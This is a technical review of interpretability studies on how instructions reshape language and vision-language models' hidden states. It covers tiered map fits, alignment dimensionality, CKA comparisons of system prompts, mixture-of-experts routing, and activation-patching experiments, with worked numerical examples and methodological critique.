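Translation explains 93.5% of the change but doesn't alter any of the distances between the stimuli. Under prompt A, the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart, as are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. Under prompt B, these distances become 4, 1 and 2.06 respectively, so the pair (0, 1) and (0, −1) goes from being tied for the farthest apart to being the closest. The Spearman correlation between the two RDMs is 0. All of this reorganisation falls within the last 5.8% of the change.

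The same holds for any translation and any rigid map with uniform scaling. For two stimuli $i$ and $j$,

$$\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j)\rVert = c\,\lVert (x_i - x_j)\,Q\rVert = c\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert.$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ cancel in the subtraction, and $Q$ preserves lengths, so the map multiplies every distance by the same $c$ (which is 1 for a translation). The order of the distances stays the same, and so does their correlation with any target RDM. The silhouette score doesn't change either, because $c$ appears in both its numerator and denominator. This holds for Euclidean distances, but a translation would change distances based on the angle between states.

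The closer match to the instructed attribute under prompt B must therefore come from a part of the change that these two tiers can't capture. Moving or turning a state can still affect the answer, since later layers read from fixed directions and may respond differently to it.

The example also shows that the percentages depend strongly on the shift that all stimuli share. Translation removes an error of $N\lVert\mu^B-\mu^A\rVert^2$ for $N$ stimuli, which here is 4 × 9 = 36. If prompt B added 1 to the first coordinate instead of 3 and stretched the states by the same amount, the total error would be 6.5. Translation would explain 61.5% of it and axis-wise scaling 34.6%, although the distances between stimuli under prompt B would be unchanged. A high translation share can reflect a large common shift, a small reorganisation or both.

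### Results across models and datasets

Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that translation explains the largest share of the change. It dominates in the early layers and remains substantial at every depth. The higher tiers add smaller amounts, mainly in the middle and late layers, and these amounts tend to grow towards the output. Averaged over models, datasets and layers, the affine tier comes second and the rigid tier third. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear tier add the least, in about equal amounts. This order holds across all six groups of prompt pairs.

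These are shares of a total that grows with depth. For example, if translation explained 90% of the change at an early layer with a normalised squared distance of 0.001, it would account for 0.0009. An affine share of 10% at a late layer with a distance of 0.5 would account for 0.05, more than 50 times as much.

Causal attention may partly explain why translation dominates in the early layers. When the question comes before the text, the hidden states of the question's tokens are the same for every text. A head that copies from them to the last input token therefore adds much the same vector for every text, which amounts to a translation. This vector varies only if the head's attention weights depend on the text, or if the head also attends to text tokens that the question has already changed. Causal attention can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-2.7B's early layers show less translation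 than those of the other two language models, even though it receives the question first.

The late growth of the higher tiers probably has the same cause as the late alignment with the instructed task, since states near the output have to differ when the answers do. For example, a joyful and a sad story about a career have the same answer under the topic prompt but different answers under the emotion prompt. A translation can't add this difference because it moves both stories' states by the same amount. Like the distance curves, the profile doesn't show which layers produced the difference.

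When both prompts are yes-or-no questions, the models rely more on the rigid and affine tiers, whether the questions concern the same attribute or different ones. This could be because both prompts call for the same kind of answer, so the states share a smaller common shift and any reorganisation makes up a larger share of the change that remains.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map approximates the effect of these prompts well, and that translation accounts for most of that effect. Their variance results are consistent with the affine approximation. Translation does account for most of the effect as measured by squared distance, but the worked example shows that the map with the largest share of the variance may contribute nothing to the geometry.

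### Alignment dimensionality

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also measure how many directions contribute to the alignment between the two sets of states. This alignment dimensionality is the number of singular values of the cross-covariance $C$ that exceed 1% of the largest one. In the worked example, the singular values are 4 and 1, so the dimensionality is 2. If prompt B shrank the second coordinate to a tenth of its size instead of half, the values would be 4 and 0.2. The smaller value would then be 5% of the larger, so it would count at a threshold of 1% but not at 10%. They tried both thresholds and found the same overall pattern.

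EmotionalStory repeatedly has higher dimensionality than WritingStyle or Number, even where the rigid tier explains little additional variance. The researchers take this to mean that switching between topic and emotion produces a richer, more distributed alignment.

However, the measure counts the directions along which the stimuli vary under both prompts, whether or not anything rotates. The worked example has a dimensionality of 2 and no rotation. If prompt B changed nothing, $C$ would only describe how the prompt-A states vary, and the count would be the number of directions in which they vary noticeably. EmotionalStory draws on 120 scenarios, while WritingStyle repeats the same content in six styles, so part of the difference between the datasets may come from the variety of the texts.

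### Rewording the instruction

A fitted map might depend on the exact words of prompt B. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of a question and fitted a map from prompt A to each one. They then checked how well each map predicted the states under the original wording, for stimuli not used in fitting. For comparison, they also fitted a map to the original wording.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on EmotionalStory, the paraphrase maps did almost as well as the original map, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B on StyleTransfer, they came close to the original map mainly in the deeper layers. This suggests that the states depend on the instruction's wording in early layers and more on its meaning in deeper ones, and that this shift happens deeper in the vision-language model. But the two cases differ in model, dataset and kind of input, so comparing them can't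 show which difference accounts for the later shift.

The test would be stronger with a control, such as fitting a map from the topic question to a question about writing style and measuring how well it predicts the states under the emotion question. If it did nearly as well as the maps fitted using paraphrases, the maps would mostly capture features common to many questions.

Other evidence shows that rewording an instruction still affects the hidden states in later layers. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained an intervention to imitate a prompt's effect on the hidden states. At every layer, it adds a vector whose direction is fixed for that layer and whose strength depends on the token. They tested it on sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From layer 10 onwards, the intervention matched the hidden states under a given instruction more closely than other instructions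 that elicit sycophancy did.

The two findings are compatible. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measure error relative to the change from a topic question to an emotion question, so a difference between two emotion questions can be real but small by comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte average over the response tokens, while the paraphrase test uses only the last input token.

### Transferring a map to another dataset

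In a second test of generality, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps on all the stimuli of one dataset and applied them to another, using the same pair of prompts. They did this in both directions, between EmotionalStory and WritingStyle for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and between StyleTransfer and EmoSet for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

When applied to a different dataset, the maps still explained a substantial part of the change, but the tiers contributed in different proportions. The largest loss came when Llama's maps were fitted on EmotionalStory and applied to WritingStyle. The translation share fell markedly in the deeper layers, and most of that loss was offset by increases in the affine tier and the unexplained remainder. Maps fitted on WritingStyle transferred better to EmotionalStory. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, translation dominated within each dataset, but transfer increased the affine, nonlinear and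 unexplained shares.

The worked example shows how the affine tier can gain when translation loses. Suppose a second dataset has the same four points, moved by 2 along the first coordinate, and prompt B follows the same rule, $(3 + 2x,\ 0.5y)$. The mean now moves from (2, 0) to (7, 0), a shift of 5. A translation fitted on this dataset would explain 97.6% of the change. The translation from the original dataset adds only 3 and explains 82.0%. The original axis-wise map still predicts every point exactly, so the higher tiers account for the remaining 18%.

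The best translation thus depends on where a dataset's states lie, even if prompt B applies the same rule everywhere. A lower translation share after transfer means that the share within one dataset partly describes that dataset, but the model may still process both datasets in the same way.

The asymmetry between the two text datasets has no established cause. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that the fitted maps capture dataset-specific structure to different degrees. EmotionalStory's maps transfer less well even though it has the higher alignment dimensionality, and a more varied dataset might be expected to produce more general maps.

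Transfer is also a stricter test than cross-validation within a dataset. The researchers say they stratified their folds across stimuli, but do not mention grouping stimuli by content. If the six versions of a WritingStyle passage can fall into different folds, nearly every held-out passage has another version of it in the training data. The same problem could affect StyleTransfer, which contains photographs rendered in several styles. Cross-validated scores on these datasets may therefore overstate how well the maps predict new content.

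### Coordinates, sample size and network width

The boundary between the axis-wise and affine tiers depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose that we describe the four points of the worked example with axes turned by 45 degrees. Prompt B still stretches the states by 2 in one direction and by 0.5 in the perpendicular direction, but both directions now lie between the axes. Apart from the shift, the map becomes

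$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75\\ 0.75 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best factor for each coordinate is now 1.25, the same as in the uniform map, so axis-wise scaling adds nothing. The entire 5.8% moves to the affine tier, although the points and the distances between them are the same. A transformer's hidden coordinates are partly arbitrary in this way. Apart from the normalisation steps, rotating the residual stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's outputs unchanged. A small axis-wise share is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't rescale features separately, because it may rescale them in directions that don't line up with the coordinates.

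The datasets also have too few stimuli to cover all the directions in which a new state might differ. The six models' hidden states have between 2,560 and 4,096 coordinates, while the datasets contain 1,000 to 1,920 stimuli, and each fold uses four fifths of them for fitting. Of the tiers, translation leaves the part of a state in the uncovered directions unchanged, the ridge formula removes it, and the rigid map turns it in a direction that the data don't determine. The increments partly reflect these defaults if much of the variation lies in the uncovered directions, but the effect is small if the states vary mostly in a few hundred directions.

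A similar experiment suggests that linear maps can generalise from few examples. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) predicted how the final-layer hidden state for a query in Llama-3.1-8B changes when about 30 labelled examples come before it. They fitted each map on 256 queries, far fewer than the hidden state's 4,096 coordinates, and added the predicted change to the state for new queries. The table gives the average accuracy on eight text-classification datasets. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting label probabilities and those produced with the actual examples, where 0 means identical.

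| Map | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Same shift for every query | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| Linear | 75.2% | 0.147 |
| Network with one full-width hidden layer | 77.7% | 0.132 |

The model scored 63.5% without any examples or map and 82.7% with the examples, so the linear map closed more than half of the gap on queries it had not seen. The map was still improving with more data, as going from 128 to 256 queries lowered the divergence from 0.178 to 0.147. Changing the ridge penalty tenfold had little effect. Kwon and colleagues apply ridge regression to the change in the state, so their map leaves directions the data doesn't cover unchanged, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte's formula removes them. This makes Kwon and colleagues' map safer to fit with few examples.

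The constant shift did worse than no map at all, so a translation's share of the variance may not reflect its importance. However, Kwon and colleagues study examples rather than instructions, and only in the final layer, where translation should be least sufficient.

Their 16-layer nonlinear network reached 79.4%, more than halfway from the linear map's score to the score with actual examples. The nonlinear tier adds little in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results, but their network has only 512 hidden units. Its outputs can vary in at most 512 directions, while the outputs of an affine map on states with 4,096 coordinates can vary in all 4,096. The network can't exactly reproduce even a translation, which adds the same vector to every state and so preserves every direction of variation.

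The top tier is thus not strictly nested in practice. This follows from the network's width. Cheng and Kriegeskorte do not discuss this limitation, although they do describe their nonlinear share as a lower bound. The nonlinear increment combines a gain from allowing a nonlinear map with a possible loss from the narrow hidden layer, so a value near zero could hide a real nonlinear effect. Training the network to predict the affine map's errors would avoid this problem, because the network would no longer need to reproduce the affine part.

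### What a map at the last token can miss

All five tiers predict the prompt-B state from the prompt-A state at the last input token. If the prompt-A state lacks some information, even the most flexible map can't recover it. Under "Are there people?", the last token may carry little about the exact number of people, because the count is still in the image tokens and no attention head has copied it there. The prediction for "How many people?" would then have a large error, which would look like a complicated transformation even though the model may only have copied different information from elsewhere in the prompt.

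The last input token may also be unrepresentative of later ones. Heyman and Vandeputte took responses that a model had written under a steering prompt and ran them through the model again without that prompt. The difference between the hidden states in the two runs shows the prompt's effect at each token of the response. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The effect varied similarly for other traits and models.

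The kind of change can also vary between instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte's interventions, which use one direction per layer, imitated personality prompts well. For several formatting instructions, training barely reduced the difference between the intervention's effect and the prompt's, which suggests that those instructions change the states in more than one direction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's questions mostly call for a short answer that begins right after the measured token. An instruction to write three sections has to influence hundreds of tokens, but a map fitted at the last input token describes only the state from which the response starts.

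## Comparing models, tasks and training stages

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's tier shares vary between models, datasets and kinds of prompt pair. The variation could come from differences in how models follow instructions, in the prompt formats, in the texts or in how well each model does the task.

### How the profiles differ

Among the three language models, translation explains less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B, while rotation, scaling and the nonlinear tier explain more. OPT-2.7B also has a larger affine share in the intermediate layers. Among the vision-language models, BLIP-2 keeps a larger translation share in the late layers than LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

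The task also matters, especially in OPT-2.7B. When the prompts are open questions about different attributes, this model's rigid share is much higher for WritingStyle than for EmotionalStory or Number, where translation dominates. However, the datasets differ in more than the task. For example, EmotionalStory consists of short stories, while some Number texts are fragments of about seven words. Alignment dimensionality also differs between models. It tends to be lowest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so fewer strong directions connect that model's states under the two prompts.

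The rigid and affine shares are larger on average for pairs of yes-or-no questions, but the pattern varies between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B have their highest rigid shares when both questions concern the same attribute, such as a question about joy followed by one about sadness, while OPT-2.7B relies more on translation for these pairs.

### Possible causes

Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B may use a low-dimensional "instruction code", while OPT-2.7B spreads a prompt's effect over more directions. A large translation share is weak evidence for such a code, because each prompt pair has only one translation vector and the vectors for different pairs could point in unrelated directions. Researchers could test the idea by collecting the vectors for many pairs and counting the directions needed to describe them. EmotionalStory alone has sixteen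 suitable yes-or-no questions.

OPT-2.7B also differs from the other two language models in ways unrelated to a code. It is the smallest of the three and the only base model, and its question-and-answer template puts the measured token at the end of "Answer:" instead of in a chat marker.

Probe results can depend on token position. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trains probes to predict which instruction a model will follow when the system prompt and the user conflict. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, the probes work well at the token position where they were trained, but those trained at the end of the system prompt perform close to chance at other positions, and vice versa.

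Post-training can also change hidden states differently across model families. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of small models on a test of syntax. In Llama-3.2-1B, post-training lowered the best probe's accuracy by 23% and the model's own accuracy by 11%. In Qwen3-0.6B, the model's use of the information fell more (14.1%) than the probe's accuracy (11.2%). OPT-2.7B therefore can't represent base models in general. A better comparison would run the base and post-trained versions of one model, such as OLMo-2, with both templates.

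For BLIP-2, Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that the Q-Former may encode multimodal information as a steering vector that persists into the deeper layers. This is hard to reconcile with BLIP-2's design, where the visual vectors have the same hidden states under both prompts, so the shift between prompts has to start from the question's tokens. BLIP-2's language model is OPT-2.7B, so this is again a comparison between a base language model and post-trained ones.

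A simpler explanation may be that BLIP-2's answers depend less on the image. Suppose a model answered "yes" to "Are there people?" and "two" to "How many people?" for every photograph. Changing the prompt could then move every final state by the same vector, and translation would explain the whole change. A high translation share can therefore be a sign that the model is failing the task. Cheng and Kriegeskorte pool their behavioural scores over models, so those scores can't rule this out for BLIP-2 or OPT-2.7B.

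### Layer stages in multi-task tuning

Another way to study training is to compare differently trained versions of the same model. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, asked which layers change when a model learns many tasks at once. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on more than 60 language datasets with ten instruction templates each. They also fine-tuned a separate specialist copy on each dataset. For every task, they ran the multi-task model and the specialist on the same inputs and compared their last-token states layer by layer. High similarity suggests the multi-task model has learned what the specialist learned.

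Their similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two tables of states $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ with their means subtracted,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde Y\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the tables differ only by a translation, a rotation and a uniform scaling, which are the changes that the first two tiers allow. Stretching the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) by 2 along the first coordinate and by 0.5 along the second gives a CKA of 0.75 between the original and stretched points. Shifting all the stretched points by the same amount doesn't change this value.

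Zhao and colleagues divided the multi-task model into three stages:

| Layers | Stage | Similarity to the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | for many tasks, lower than the original Llama 2's |
| 10–15 | Transition | high for all tasks |
| 16–32 | Refinement | still high, though somewhat less so |

The original Llama 2 became less similar to the specialist models in deeper layers. It stayed close to them on tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, but not on translation or summarisation. After multi-task tuning, the model was highly similar to the specialists from layer 10 onwards, even on translation. The states of different tasks formed clearer clusters from about layer 10. Covering 99% of the variance in these states took more dimensions than in the original model.

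The evidence for the shared stage is the weakest. Zhao and colleagues infer it from the multi-task model's lower similarity to the specialists in layers 1 to 9, but a difference in training length could produce the same pattern. All the models started from Llama 2, but the specialists trained for at most 10,000 steps and the multi-task model for up to 100,000. If the specialists' early layers barely changed, they would resemble Llama 2's layers more than the multi-task model's, whether or not the tasks share representations.

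The stages also did not fully carry over to seven tasks left out of training, where similarity varied so much that the researchers could not identify a transition stage. They trained one model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights. The boundaries at layers 9 and 15 are therefore best read as describing one training run.

Later results make it unlikely that all models share the same boundary. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, an instruction already made categories easier to separate at layer 8. In a comparison of more models, the layers where an instruction changes the states differed sharply between model families.

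### System prompts in models of up to 72 billion parameters

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 17 post-trained models with 20 short system prompts and 100 queries. They used CKA to compare each query's token states with and without the system prompt, averaged the result over queries, and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. The table shows the share of changed layers for some of the model families.

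| Family | Parameters | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 3.6%, 17.9%, 18.8%, 20.1% |
| Llama 3 | 3B, 8B, 70B | 35.7%, 59.4%, 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 46.2%, 45.2% |
| Mistral | 7B | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 7B | 68.8% |

Model family predicts the share much better than model size does. In Qwen2.5 the share levels off after 14 billion parameters, while in the Llama models it rises up to 70 billion. However, the Llama models differ in more than size, because the 8B model is Nemotron-Nano, a derivative that was trained further. Usama and Chang also warn that differences in chat templates may affect comparisons between models.

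The depth of the sharpest change also varies between models. CKA fell most steeply in the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, but in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo-2 and the smaller Qwen models. These results are hard to fit to a single sequence of shared, transition and refinement layers, although the studies make different comparisons. Usama and Chang add a prompt to the same model, while Zhao and colleagues compare models with different training.

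The kind of instruction made an equally large difference. In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona changed 50.3% of the layers on average, and formatting instructions changed 44.5%. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, about the same as near-empty prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona instructions changed 81.5% of the layers and safety instructions 9.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

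Usama and Chang trained probes to identify which of the five categories a system prompt belonged to, using the change in the hidden states. In the 14 smaller models, the probes were at least 85% accurate at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions but don't restructure their computation in response.

That conclusion is stronger than CKA can support. A safety instruction could shift all the tokens of a query in the same direction, and CKA would stay at 1 even if the shift changed the answer. The researchers cite evidence that refusal depends on a single direction, which would fit such a shift. They also found that restrictive safety prompts and "You have no restrictions" had nearly identical CKA profiles, with a mean correlation of 0.997. This shows that the changes were similar in size at the same layers, but opposite shifts would also give identical profiles.

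The 0.95 threshold is reasonable because the ranking of the models was almost the same for thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99. With no change of prompt, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the mean, not the roughly 300 that Usama and Chang cite to justify it.

In a patching test on coding queries, the researchers replaced the states at five layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, the output changed more when they did this at the five layers the system prompt had changed most than at the five it had changed least. This links the changed layers to behaviour, but some of the difference is expected, because replacing a state with a nearly identical one can't change the output much.

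### Task categories in four models

*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens) examined the layers at which linear probes can identify different kinds of task. It used 215 prompts from 16 categories and 128 probes spread over the layers of four post-trained models. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became identifiable in earlier layers than others, and this pattern was broadly consistent across the models. The models differed more in the late layers, where probe accuracy dropped in Mistral-7B.

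The finer ordering of the categories is unreliable. The default analysis rescaled the hidden states to standard units. When Bouwens used the raw states instead, the ranking correlated with the default ranking at only 0.287, and when every state was scaled to the same length, the correlation fell to 0.101. With 16 categories, the design could reliably detect only correlations between models of about 0.65 or higher. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers, and makes no claim about which layers cause an answer.

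With about 13 prompts per category, a probe might also succeed by recognising typical words, such as "north" in a navigation task. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests for a similar problem when predicting which capabilities a query requires. It compares probes on four models with classifiers that use only the words or a general-purpose sentence embedding. All are trained on the same 1,600 queries and are also tested on a second, deliberately deceptive set. A similar control would show how much of the category structure goes beyond vocabulary.

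### Expert selection in mixture-of-experts models

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers can directly record which parts of a layer process each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) notes that on one leaderboard, the ten top-ranked models with published architectures all had this design, so findings from ordinary models may not carry over to the largest systems.

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, studied a post-trained version of OLMoE-1B-7B. Each of its 16 layers has 64 experts, and the router selects eight of them for every token. The study used 80 prompts, 20 each for code, mathematics, stories and factual questions. For each prompt and layer, Avinash calculated each expert's share of the router's selections, then compared prompts by the cosine similarity of these shares.

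The average similarity was 0.84 for prompts of the same category and 0.62 for prompts of different categories. Simulated random choices with balanced use of the experts gave a similarity between these two values. A classifier given only the expert shares identified the category 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The categories were hardest to tell apart in the early layers and easiest around layer 13.

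These differences may not come from the instruction. Requests for code and for stories use different words, and the recordings also cover the 32 tokens the model generated. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that experts in the late layers of OLMoE-1B-7B mostly do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and promote particular output tokens. The peak at layer 13 could therefore partly reflect what the model was writing. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would need to keep the rest of the text fixed and count the experts before the answer begins.

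*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) finds that many experts are active together across domains, and calls this group a "standing committee". This is compatible with the average cosine similarity that Avinash found between categories. If two tasks each used eight experts equally and had five in common, their similarity would be 0.625, which is close to that average.

Expert choices also show only part of how processing differs. The router scores the experts by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so changes to the state that the matrix maps to zero don't affect the choice. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* uses this to separate the part of the state that controls expert selection from the part that has no effect on the router's scores. It also finds that single experts respond to unrelated concepts, while the sequence of experts that a token passes through has a clearer structure.

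Differences also appear within experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks individual neurons by domain. The top-ranked sets overlapped by 68% to 81% within a domain and by 19% to 37% between domains. Expert selection explains part of this gap, but not all of it. Two instructions could therefore activate the same experts but different neurons within them.

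### Prompts that name an expert

Users often begin a prompt with a line such as "You are a Math Expert." In *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, Zhang, Li and Li (2026) tested whether this narrows a model's activity, as if it had selected an expert. They used three models without a router and put an expert instruction or a tag such as "[RouteTag=math]" before problems in mathematics, formatting and common-sense reasoning, about 200 in each domain.

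They measured how concentrated each hidden state is with Hoyer sparsity,

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert h\rVert_1/\lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. The value is 1 if only one coordinate differs from zero, and 0 if all have the same size. The table shows how much each prefix changed the average.

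| Model | Early third: tag | Early third: expert | Middle third: tag | Middle third: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.015 | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.016 | −0.017 | −0.012 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

Both prefixes, the expert instructions and the tag, spread the activity over more coordinates. Zhang and colleagues report much smaller effects in the last third of the layers. Expert instructions usually had a larger effect than the tag, except in Qwen3-8B's early layers, where the tag's effect was larger.

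A tag containing a meaningless string had almost no effect, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the change. But the score is averaged over all the prompt's tokens, apparently including the prefix. If the words of "You are a Math Expert" have less concentrated states than the average token, adding them lowers the score even if the states of the problem's own tokens don't change. Measuring only the problem's tokens would show whether their states change.

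The models differed more clearly in their attention. The expert instruction lowered the final layer's attention from the last input token to domain keywords, such as "equation", by about 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but raised it by 0.016 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Any added text takes up some of the attention, which could explain the falls in Llama and Qwen but not the rise in Mistral.

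Less concentrated activity was also a poor guide to how certain the model's predictions were. With expert instructions, the correlation between the drop in sparsity and the drop in uncertainty about the next token was 0.31 in Qwen3-8B, 0.19 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues describe the last two as near zero, though both are statistically significant. Even the correlation in Qwen3-8B accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between problems.

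## Inserting the fitted maps to change behaviour

The fitted maps predict how hidden states change with the prompt, but accurate predictions don't show that these changes affect the answer. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the predicted states into the model. This is activation patching, with the inserted states coming from a map instead of another run.

### The procedure

The researchers ran the model with prompt A on a stimulus not used to fit the map. At one layer, they replaced the last input token's hidden state with its mapped version. The remaining layers then ran as usual, and the model generated up to 50 tokens, taking the most probable token at each step.

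Lists of keywords determine how each answer is scored. An answer is relevant if it addresses prompt B's attribute at all, for example by naming any emotion, and accurate if it names the right one. The lists include synonyms, so "post-impressionism" and "starry night" count as van Gogh. The scoring can still be wrong, for example when an answer says "no" to imply a count of zero, because a list of numbers may not include that word.

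They also computed the RDM correlation and the silhouette score of the mapped states. These scores depend only on the map and the prompt-A states, so they show how well the map reproduces the target geometry but not whether the model uses it.

Prompt B was always an open question, because a bias towards "yes" could have distorted the scores on yes-or-no questions, which also don't provide several labels to compare. The results therefore don't cover pairs of yes-or-no questions, for which the rigid and affine tiers explain more of the change.

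### The reference condition

For comparison, the researchers inserted the stimulus's true prompt-B state, taken from a separate run. Everything else in the receiving run still came from prompt A, so later layers could attend to the words "Are there people?" In a normal run with prompt B, the context contains "How many people?" instead.

How much this difference matters depends on the layer. If the inserted state replaces the last layer's output, the first token of the answer has to match prompt B's, because the model computes that token from the inserted state alone. In an early layer, the two states are still nearly the same, so replacing one with the other changes little.

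Even a late insertion doesn't control the rest of the answer, since the model computes each further token with prompt A in its context. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that if an added vector makes one token's state equal to a state from another prompt, the states at the next token will almost surely differ. The theorem concerns exact equality, so the difference could be very small.

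Cheng and Kriegeskorte treat the reference condition as an upper bound for the fitted maps. It is a sensible standard, but a map could in principle outperform it by overshooting the prompt-B state and so offsetting the influence of prompt A's words.

### Results by tier

The main results are averages over all the models and datasets, for open questions about different attributes. Translation and the rigid map with uniform scaling leave both geometry scores at prompt A's level, because they preserve relative distances. Axis-wise scaling improves the scores, and affine maps nearly recover prompt B's geometry. The nonlinear map scores best, but its gain over the affine map is smaller than the affine map's gain over axis-wise scaling.

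Translation alone changes behaviour substantially, and each more flexible type of map brings relevance and accuracy closer to the reference. The largest difference is between translation and these more flexible maps.

Geometry and behaviour therefore improve at different tiers. The rigid map produces better answers than translation even though it can't bring the distances closer to the target. In the four-story example, joyful and sad stories differ by 1 along one direction under the topic prompt. If later layers read emotion from another direction, they can't use this difference, and a translation doesn't change its direction. A rotation can turn it to the direction those layers read without changing any distances.

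Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that linear mixing across coordinates may be a key part of how prompts reorganise states around a task, and the geometry scores support this. But just rotating and resizing the whole cloud of states provides part of the benefit for behaviour, so answers can improve even when the distances between states don't match the task any better.

### From detecting people to counting them

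The researchers list LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answers for seven COCO photographs, with insertions at layer 22 of 28. The table shows the answers for two source prompts, with all numbers written as digits. "Rigid" means the map with uniform scaling. The reference answers are the same for both source prompts.

| Photograph | People: translation | People: rigid | People: affine | Capital: rigid | Capital: affine | Reference |
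|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

When the source is "Are there people in this image?", translation already turns each "yes" into a number that varies with the photograph. Translation leaves "no" unchanged, while the rigid map turns it into 0. Only the affine and nonlinear maps reproduce the reference answer for photograph 6. The researchers don't list the true counts, so the examples show agreement with the reference but not accuracy.

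When the source question is "What is the capital of France?", the unmodified model answers "Paris". With the translation map, all the listed answers are "two". The rigid map gives counts that vary with the photograph, and five of the seven match the reference. The affine map also matches five. It corrects the answer for photograph 3 but gets photograph 7 wrong.

A third source prompt, "What is 2+2?", gives nearly the same result. Translation produces "two" for every photograph except number 5, where the answer is "4". This "4" might be the number of people in the photograph or the model's original answer.

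### Where the count comes from

Comparing the source prompts is informative because translation shifts only the mean of the states. The translated states therefore centre on the average counting state whatever the source prompt was, and each photograph's state differs from that average just as it differed from the average under prompt A.

After the question about France, these differences did not change the answer, and the model gave "two", a plausible count for an average photograph. After "Are there people?", the same kind of shift led to answers of 1, 2, 4 and 5. This suggests that the last token's state already contained usable information about the count, although the question asked only whether there were people.

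The results with the rigid maps suggest that some of this information may be present even after the question about France. The same map applies to every photograph, so it can't supply the individual counts. If the count appears as a small difference in a direction that later layers don't read as a number, a rotation could align it with a direction they do read that way, and the scaling could enlarge it.

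But the count could also enter after the insertion. The experiment doesn't block attention, so the last token can still collect information from the image tokens in the remaining layers, and the rigid map may produce a state that makes the attention heads do so. The repeated "two" after translation is some evidence against this, because those states were also centred on the average counting state, yet the later layers did not correct the count. Even so, small differences between states can change what a head attends to, and the words of the source question remain in the context.

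To separate the two explanations, one could insert the mapped state from a photograph of five people into a run on a photograph of two. An answer of "five" would show that the state contained the count, while "two" would suggest that the model got the count by attending to the image in later layers. Another test would be to block the last token's attention to the image after the insertion.

### Longer answers in Qwen3-VL

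In Qwen3-VL-8B, the same change from detecting to counting often needed an affine map. The researchers inserted states at layer 27 of 36, a similar relative depth, and reported the first sentence of each answer for five photographs. With the translation map, every answer still confirmed that there were people, usually with "Based on the image provided, yes". The rigid map produced a count for two photographs, axis-wise scaling for three and the affine map for all five.

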